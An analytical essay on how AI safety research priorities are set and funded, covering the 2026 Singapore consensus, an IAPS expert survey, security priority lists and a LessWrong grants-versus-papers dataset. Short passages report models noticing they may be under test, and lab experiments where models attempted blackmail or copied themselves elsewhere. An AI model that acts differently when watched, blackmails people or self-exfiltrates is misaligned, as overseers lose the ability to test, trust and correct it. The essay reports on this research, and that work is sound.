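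The conference met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and the new edition came out in July. Its main structural change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that weren't prevented. In the 2025 edition, this was the last subsection of the control area. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because incidents kept happening despite efforts to prevent them. It now covers incident reporting, protection of critical infrastructure, and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they did.

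Hacking had the clearest effect on the list. Anthropic had reported that attackers used its model for a largely automated hacking campaign in 2025, and its later Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They ask for harder tests of hacking ability and for tools that help defenders write and distribute patches quickly. Finding flaws faster helps the public only if someone fixes them before an attacker uses them.

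Several developers could also no longer rule out that their models would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. This led Bengio and colleagues to ask for more uplift studies and, outside AI, for screening of synthetic DNA orders.

The section on open-weight models responds to how quickly those models are catching up with the best closed ones, which they trail by three to 12 months on common benchmarks. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that a few dozen steps of further training could often undo the best protections. Bengio and colleagues report that newer methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps, which still takes little compute. They are more hopeful about filtering the training data. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material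 later as methods applied after training did.

Models that resist oversight were partly a practical problem for testers. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it might be in a test, and concluded that Apollo's tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Companies had also started using AI to supervise other AI. Bengio and colleagues therefore want tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and ways to check whether AI supervisors are trustworthy. They cite laboratory experiments in which models attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but judge that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control.

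A companion report on AI agents set out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. Companies had released many more agents in 2025, and doubts about their reliability and security were holding back adoption.

Two other subjects, the science of measuring AI risk and the building of deliberately flawed models for testing safety methods, no longer have their own headings. Mathematical guarantees went from two headings to one, with a note that the methods aren't practical for the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure how much practical value mechanistic interpretability adds.

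They are even more critical of scalable oversight, a main topic for OpenAI's Superalignment team and the British institute. They use the term "safetywashing" for research that claims a safety motive but has no net safety benefit, and they warn that a method for supervising very capable AI may encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. The warning seems fair, but such systems will still need supervision if companies build them anyway.

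Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, in a list of research topics, that research may not be the main bottleneck. They say that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them. On AI-generated sexual images of children, for example, they describe the science as comparatively mature and blame the lack of common standards and adoption. More grants would do little where companies decline to use filters that already work.

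### Scoring 105 topics

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ranked the topics, which the Singapore contributors had avoided doing. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers the survey used as examples of those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, each rating only the areas they knew.

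For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was about importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion in damage. The other was about tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied them:

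promise = average importance × average tractability

The maximum is 5 × 5 = 25. These areas came top:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
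| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |

Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Every area about groups of agents ranked in the top 30, while most of the lowest-ranked areas were theories of how neural networks learn. Debate, the British institute's speciality, ranked 32nd.

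Multiplying the two averages matters more than it may seem to. "Access control and interface hardening", which means restricting who and what can reach a model's parameters, had one of the highest scores for importance. "Uncertainty quantification", which means measuring how much confidence a model's answers deserve, had middling scores for both:

- Access control: 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06
- Uncertainty quantification: 3.75 × 3.75 = 14.06

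Both pairs of scores add up to 7.5, so a simple average would have produced a tie. Multiplying the scores favors balanced pairs, because for any fixed total the product falls by the square of half the gap between them. Access control's scores are 2 apart, so its product is one point lower than uncertainty quantification's, which is why it ranked 44th and uncertainty quantification ranked 35th.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two scores because they thought an area should do well on both questions. That is reasonable for a foundation with $10 million to spend, but a government with $500 million would need to ask a different question about tractability and might well put access control near the top.

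O'Brien and colleagues did single out areas that were important but not tractable at $10 million over two years. Their summary counts eight and names six, while their table of the largest gaps has nine rows. The likeliest eight are those with a gap of at least one point:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 |
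| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting a model's parameters and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing, which isolates data and models in protected hardware while in use | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
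| Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Most of these are security engineering, for which O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million lasting two to five years. The groups overlap, because the work on how models reason is also among the 15 most promising areas. O'Brien and colleagues say every area in that group had to average at least 4 on both questions, but this one scored 3.5 for tractability.

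### How much the ranking can bear

The top-ranked area received three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to sixth. The ranking also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, research on evaluation methods, in 14th place, would overtake work on how language models reason, in 12th.

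Work on finding hidden abilities is a safer choice than its sixth place suggests. Sixteen people rated it, more than rated any other area, and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area. Raters disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be proved, the approach behind Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. A funder who saw only this area's middling averages of 3.92 and 3.33 would miss how sharply its 12 raters were divided.

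O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. These included everything on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, so their absence from the ranking doesn't mean experts think they matter less. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also dropped out, although a year later Bengio and colleagues treated measuring that automation as a priority.

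The choice of respondents probably raised the scores too. Specialists rated the areas they knew, so many were judging whether their own subject deserved $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues found it encouraging that 52 of the 53 thought at least one area was both important and tractable, but that is what one would expect researchers to say. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how far respondents favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many.

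### Security gets lists of its own

By mid-2026 security had become a separate subject for panels of this kind. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from companies, government and civil society, held a workshop, and ranked priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness. More than 20 people took part. Much of the resulting list isn't research. The item ranked most important is a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, followed by better sharing of information about incidents.

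The rankings by importance and cost-effectiveness differ in much the same way as the IAPS scores. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and tamper-proof hardware to protect a model's parameters came eighth, but neither is among the six most cost-effective items. The three most cost-effective are a library of trusted resources, specifications for "red-teaming" (staged attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), and playbooks for responding to incidents. All three are mainly written material, so it makes sense that they are cheap, but the Wilson Center's audit of the White House plan showed that an agency can easily finish a document without improving much else.

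Some of the people behind the ranking stand to gain from it. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, and Irregular staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this in detail. RAND, the research organisation that co-produced it, told the peer reviewers about the conflict of interest and asked them to look for signs of bias. This is a sensible precaution, but red-teaming specifications still ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

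The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings governments, companies and charities together, focused on research into how attackers might use AI. It worked with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, to consult researchers and funders in ten countries, partly through a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes, the *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026). The Forum published the findings that July in a white paper, *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026).

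It mainly argues that this research falls between AI safety and cybersecurity. AI safety researchers mostly study how a model behaves, while cybersecurity specialists start from attacks that have already happened. Each field has its own funders, and reviewers in either may mark down a proposal that needs expertise from both. One respondent, from a Turkish public agency, said that good interdisciplinary projects often fail because the reviewers have the wrong expertise.

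Slow funding is another problem. An American philanthropy told the Forum that it takes at least five months to get from a call for proposals to payment. In early 2026, the British institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A project designed around one generation of models could be out of date before the money arrived.

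The white paper's spending comparison is less solid. It estimates that philanthropies spend about one dollar on AI safety and security for every $400 spent on advancing AI, but its footnote compares roughly $200 million a year with "hundreds of billions", which would be one dollar for every $1,000 or more. Both ratios leave out what governments and companies spend on safety.

The Paris Peace Forum's remedy was an "AI-Cyber Research Priorities Roadmap" that funders and researchers would agree on together, so that some of the people choosing the topics could also pay for the research. Neither Singapore's organisers nor IAPS had tried to get that kind of commitment. According to its *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace*, the Forum planned to present the roadmap and an index of AI-related cyber threats at its annual meeting on 10–11 November 2026. It is unclear whether the roadmap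 came out on time.

At a separate meeting in Paris that week, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and experts. He said they had all made commitments on independent risk assessment, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and holding developers accountable, as The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security* reported. Independent assessment will need researchers, but the commitments were about conduct and included no list of research topics or money to study them.

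### Who acts on the lists

O'Brien and colleagues aimed their survey at funders. They urged Congress and the NSF to fund the most promising areas, and suggested that governments could also attract investment simply by naming the gaps as official priorities. Two months later, America's AI Action Plan named the three topics that became AI Forge. These match the survey's results poorly. Control of untrusted models came 15th in the survey and the testing and use of interpretability methods tied for 12th, but adversarial robustness to small changes in a model's input came 65th. The three topics did not include testing for dangerous abilities, which dominated the survey's top ten.

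Funders were closer to the Singapore list because some of them helped to write it. The 2025 contributors included David Dalrymple of ARIA, Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences and three people from Britain's AI Security Institute. The 2025 list asked for work on how groups of AI agents fail and how agents could prove their identity, and ARIA and Schmidt Sciences later co-sponsored the 2026 call on such groups. But papers by the call's own sponsors had inspired it, and the AI Security Institute's agenda was one of the sources for the Singapore draft, so at least some of the influence went from the funders to the list.

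The Paris Peace Forum's white paper makes some direct use of the 2026 edition. It summarises the edition in a box, notes that hacking now comes first among the risks the edition presents to policymakers, and treats the work it requests as what the Forum's consultation was trying to make possible. Neither list has funding so far, so a researcher who agrees with both still has to find a call for proposals that covers the topic.

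## What counts of grants and papers show across the field

A case study follows one funder, so it can't show whether money and research moved together across AI safety as a whole. In July 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong tried to find out by building a dataset of the field's history from 2005 to June 2026. It lists 323 events, 129 people and organisations, and 18 research topics. The writer concluded that money and scientific attention are "systematically out of sync", because some topics have many papers but hardly any grants, while others have plenty of grants but few papers. Some of that mismatch is probably real, but much of it appears because the topic totals leave out some of the money.

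### How the writer gathered the data

Each event is one dated, sourced fact, such as the founding of an institute, an important paper or a grant. The writer took the events from fund announcements, government pages, company reports, tax filings, archived websites and histories by people in the field.

The writer sorted the money into four categories to avoid counting any of it twice. The main category is itemised grants, with 79 entries worth $763.6 million. The others are the yearly totals of two funders, $268.5 million of venture capital for safety start-ups, and pledges and budgets. Open Philanthropy therefore appears as $176.8 million in one category and about $304.5 million in another. Pledges are separate because funders don't always pay them. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency fortune, pledged about $160 million in 2022. By the time the FTX exchange collapsed that November,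 the fund had paid out $18.7 million in AI safety grants that the writer could identify.

For papers, the writer searched titles and abstracts on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work, using a separate search for each of 23 topics. One paper can match several topics, and adding up the results would overstate the total, so the writer also ran one combined search for safety phrases that counts each paper once.

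The writer acknowledges several weaknesses in the counts. The number of events depends mostly on how thoroughly someone searched, and the search was much more thorough for recent years. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the earlier figure is only six of nine events. Broad phrases like "AI control" also pick up unrelated papers, and a phrase often comes into use years after the research starts. The word "interpretability" alone matched so much general machine learning work that removing it cut the count severalfold. The writer also says that any explanation of why a topic rose or fell is interpretation added to the data.

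### Three topics

Interpretability has only $1.04 million in itemised grants, yet its papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. To compare topics, the writer divided the papers each one had by the papers its money would predict:

gap = papers on the topic ÷ (field's average papers per dollar × topic's dollars)

If the field averages 30 papers per $1 million, a topic with $2 million would be expected to have 60. If it has 600, its gap, the ratio of actual to expected papers, is 10. The gap for interpretability is about 37, the largest in the dataset. Scalable oversight, governance and the mathematical theory of agents have more money than expected for their number of papers.

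Evaluations received no itemised grants before 2024 and about $96.7 million after that, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. That put the topic close to the field's average.

Reward modelling means training one model to predict which answers people prefer and using its predictions to train another. The dataset has no itemised grants for reward modelling, and its last event on the topic is from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published their method of learning from human choices. But the number of papers on reward modelling and related ways of training on preferences rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The writer thinks the topic left the safety agenda because it succeeded and became standard practice. This fits Open Philanthropy's decision to drop human feedback as a heading in 2025.

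### Interpretability's share did not grow

The combined search found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, a rise of about 10.9-fold. The number of papers on this topic rose slightly less, from 69 to 657, or about 9.5-fold.

| Year | Interpretability papers | All safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
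| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell for three years, then partly recovered in 2025, when interpretability papers grew 2.6-fold and safety papers as a whole grew 1.7-fold.

The ratio isn't a true share, because the interpretability search can match papers that the combined search misses. It uses terms such as "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", so it could include a study that probes a model for its knowledge of grammar, even if it has nothing to do with safety. The table is still good evidence against a takeover by interpretability.

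### What the topic totals leave out

The $1.04 million figure for interpretability is certainly too low. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, lists one Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million to the research group EleutherAI for interpretability in November 2023. The dataset also omits the NSF's $9 million for Northeastern's service for inspecting large models, since its only NSF entry is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

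Those two grants alone would raise the topic's total to about $12.6 million. If the field's average stays about the same, the gap falls from 37-fold to about threefold. Interpretability would still have more papers than expected from its grants, but the difference is small for data this rough. The data also leave out OpenAI's $10 million of Fast Grants, which named interpretability as a main topic.

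Grant records have a larger omission, which is what companies spend on salaries and computing for their own interpretability groups. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure comes from guessing the size of each team and multiplying it by twice the typical salary. It is old, since it gives Anthropic only 164 employees, and it probably undercounts computing. Even so, a small part of one year's spending would exceed all the interpretability grants in the dataset. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million from investors, which the overview counts separately as venture capital.

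General support grants are hard to assign to a topic. The writer files Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood Research under AI control, including $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. But Redwood published its first control evaluations only in December 2023, and in 2022 its researchers produced a well-known interpretability study of how the language model GPT-2 works out which name comes next in a sentence. Some of the "control" money therefore paid for interpretability. Filing the grants this way also makes funders look as if they backed control years before anyone wrote about it, when they were backing an organisation that later took it up.

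*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a similar case. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, received commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and others for both research and field-building, so a reader can't tell how much will go to any one topic. In the dataset, $83.6 million has no specific topic, and another $326.1 million, or 43% of the total, is listed under field-building. Field-building includes training programmes, and many of their students go on to write papers counted in the topic searches.

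The evaluations total has the opposite problem, because it includes money that nobody has spent yet.

| Source of evaluations money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute (budget over five years) | $36.5m |
| Australia's AI safety institute (budget over four years) | $19.7m |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0m |
| EU AI Office | $9.8m |
| AI Safety Fund (set up by AI companies) | $9.2m |
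| Open Philanthropy | $1.5m |

More than half of the total is the multi-year budgets of two government institutes, which will also pay for things other than evaluations. The surge in 2024 and 2025 is largely made up of announcements. The writer also classified £100 million for the British institute's taskforce as field-building, although testing models is one of its main jobs. Counting that sum, about $125 million, as evaluations funding would more than double the evaluations total. A gap that depends so much on one classification decision is weak evidence of whether funders neglected a topic.

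### Other counts of papers

Several people have counted safety papers in other ways, and their totals differ enormously.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities. It put 2,328 of 55,794 papers in the safety class. The yearly number of safety papers rose 24-fold, from 31 in 2021 to 744 in 2025, while the total number of accepted papers rose 2.6-fold.

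Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did much the same with 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. In 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to set up, trained a model to recognise anything close to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* instead started from about 350 known safety papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept the ones that Anthropic's model Claude confidently judged to be about safety.

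| Count | Coverage | Safety papers | Share of papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong dataset | arXiv papers with safety phrases, 2021–2025 | 7,672 | Not given |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| ETO | Articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
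| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers linked by citation, since 2020 | About 3,000 | Not given |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. Silva compared the study's labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, Silva's first screening classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) used another search, and safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error without causing harm, was prominent among the papers it found.

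Interpretability is the largest safety topic in both the conference counts and the table of interpretability papers. In Silva's data, however, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The 2020 figure is based on only 34 papers. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek language models and very similar lists of topics.

The counts give less support to the idea that reward modelling left the safety agenda. "Alignment training", which includes much of that work, is the second-largest safety topic in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* and the third-largest in Silva's count. Companies adopted the method, but many researchers who study it still present their papers as safety research.

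Some topics that funders favour hardly appear at conferences. Silva found two papers on AI control and 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, and the three-conference count found nine and 55. Companies and government institutes publish much of their testing in reports on particular models, so a well-funded topic can produce a lot of useful work but few conference papers. This may explain part of the mismatch between money and papers for evaluations.

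Silva's main concern is harm to people. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions, which classify most research on biased language models as ethics. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of every abstract, whichever class the paper was in. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. This supports Silva's argument that the field's definition of safety decides whose harms get the attention now given to safety. The number of ethics papers also kept growing, so the finding doesn't show that researchers have stopped studying racial harm.

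### Other counts of money

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that organisations explicitly working on the risks of superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016. It also warned that a researcher who moves from a poorly paid nonprofit job to OpenAI costs about ten times as much, without necessarily doing ten times the work. Comparing spending on a topic studied at universities with spending on one studied at companies raises the same problem.

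*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, shows that the 79 itemised entries are a small sample of recent grants. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund alone lists 184 grants for 2025. Longview Philanthropy's reported total for reducing AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, while the LessWrong dataset has $9 million for Longview and no grants from 2026. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and some money may appear twice when one funder gives through another.

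That growth also affects the LessWrong writer's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Over the whole period, private donors account for about $415 million of the itemised total and governments for about $339 million. Governments led in the latest years of the dataset, though part of their money is budgeted but not yet spent. Their lead may already have ended, because Coefficient Giving expects to give more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across its causes.

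A funder's total can also include money for causes other than AI safety. The LessWrong dataset includes the full yearly totals for SFF, which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, and these add up to $144 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 organisations the fund recommended that year and found that 86% of the money went to AI. For 2023, the LessWrong dataset lists $42.3 million from SFF, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the AI safety part at about $30 million.

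### What companies choose to study

Company priorities might explain what researchers work on if grants don't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. The study split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions in proportion to how many authors each had.

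Company safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Six company papers and 16 university papers studied how AI influences people's behaviour, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

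The companies have far more influence than their number of papers suggests. They published fewer than half as many papers as the universities, but their papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found that papers with Big Tech funding are more insular and cite more recent work. Researchers who want citations have a reason to work on the same topics as the companies, even if no company pays them.

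Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes. Their data fit that explanation and others. Much of the neglect isn't specific to companies, since universities devoted only about 6% of their papers to the same high-risk areas. Companies also devoted 16% of their generative AI papers to safety, against 12% for universities. And companies choose which research to publish, so they may have unpublished research on products in use. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

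*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points to a cause that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Companies hold the data about how people use their products, and they also fund much of the research on those products' effects. A university group can test which requests an open model refuses with a few computers, but it can't study how millions of people use a chatbot unless the company shares its records. That would push independent researchers towards laboratory tests of models, whatever their funders asked for.

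### Timing and cause

Dated records show that governments did not start the work of evaluating models for dangerous abilities, though they may have made it grow. ARC Evals, which later became METR, started in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, before the first itemised funding for evaluations appeared in 2024.

The year a grant was made doesn't reliably show when the work was done. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grantees would spend none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Their papers would appear later still. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants totaled $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was the three-year grant to OpenAI. A chart that compares each year's grants with the same year's papers will therefore fail to match much of the money to the research it paid for.

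The number of papers and the amount of funding can also grow together without either causing the other. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The number of safety papers doubled in 2023 and more than doubled again in 2024, and Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes in 2023. The publicity around ChatGPT could have led to both the growth in papers and the new institutes. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of five large conferences, links the growth of AI papers in general to investment and a larger research community, but does not address whether these caused it.

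For a more direct test, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full texts of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, and the next most common private funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had some link to the list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The organisations on the list published more every year, but most of the growth in safety papers came from people with no recorded connection to them.

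These funders' grants seem unlikely to have directly paid for most of the new safety papers. The funders may still have influenced people they never paid, which acknowledgements would not show. The count also misses some links, including an estimated 10% of affiliations with the organisations on its list.

None of these datasets includes rejected applicants, so nobody can use them to repeat Myers's comparison for AI safety. The LessWrong dataset also has no separate recipient column, so a reader can trace money from a funder to a topic but not to the people who wrote the papers.
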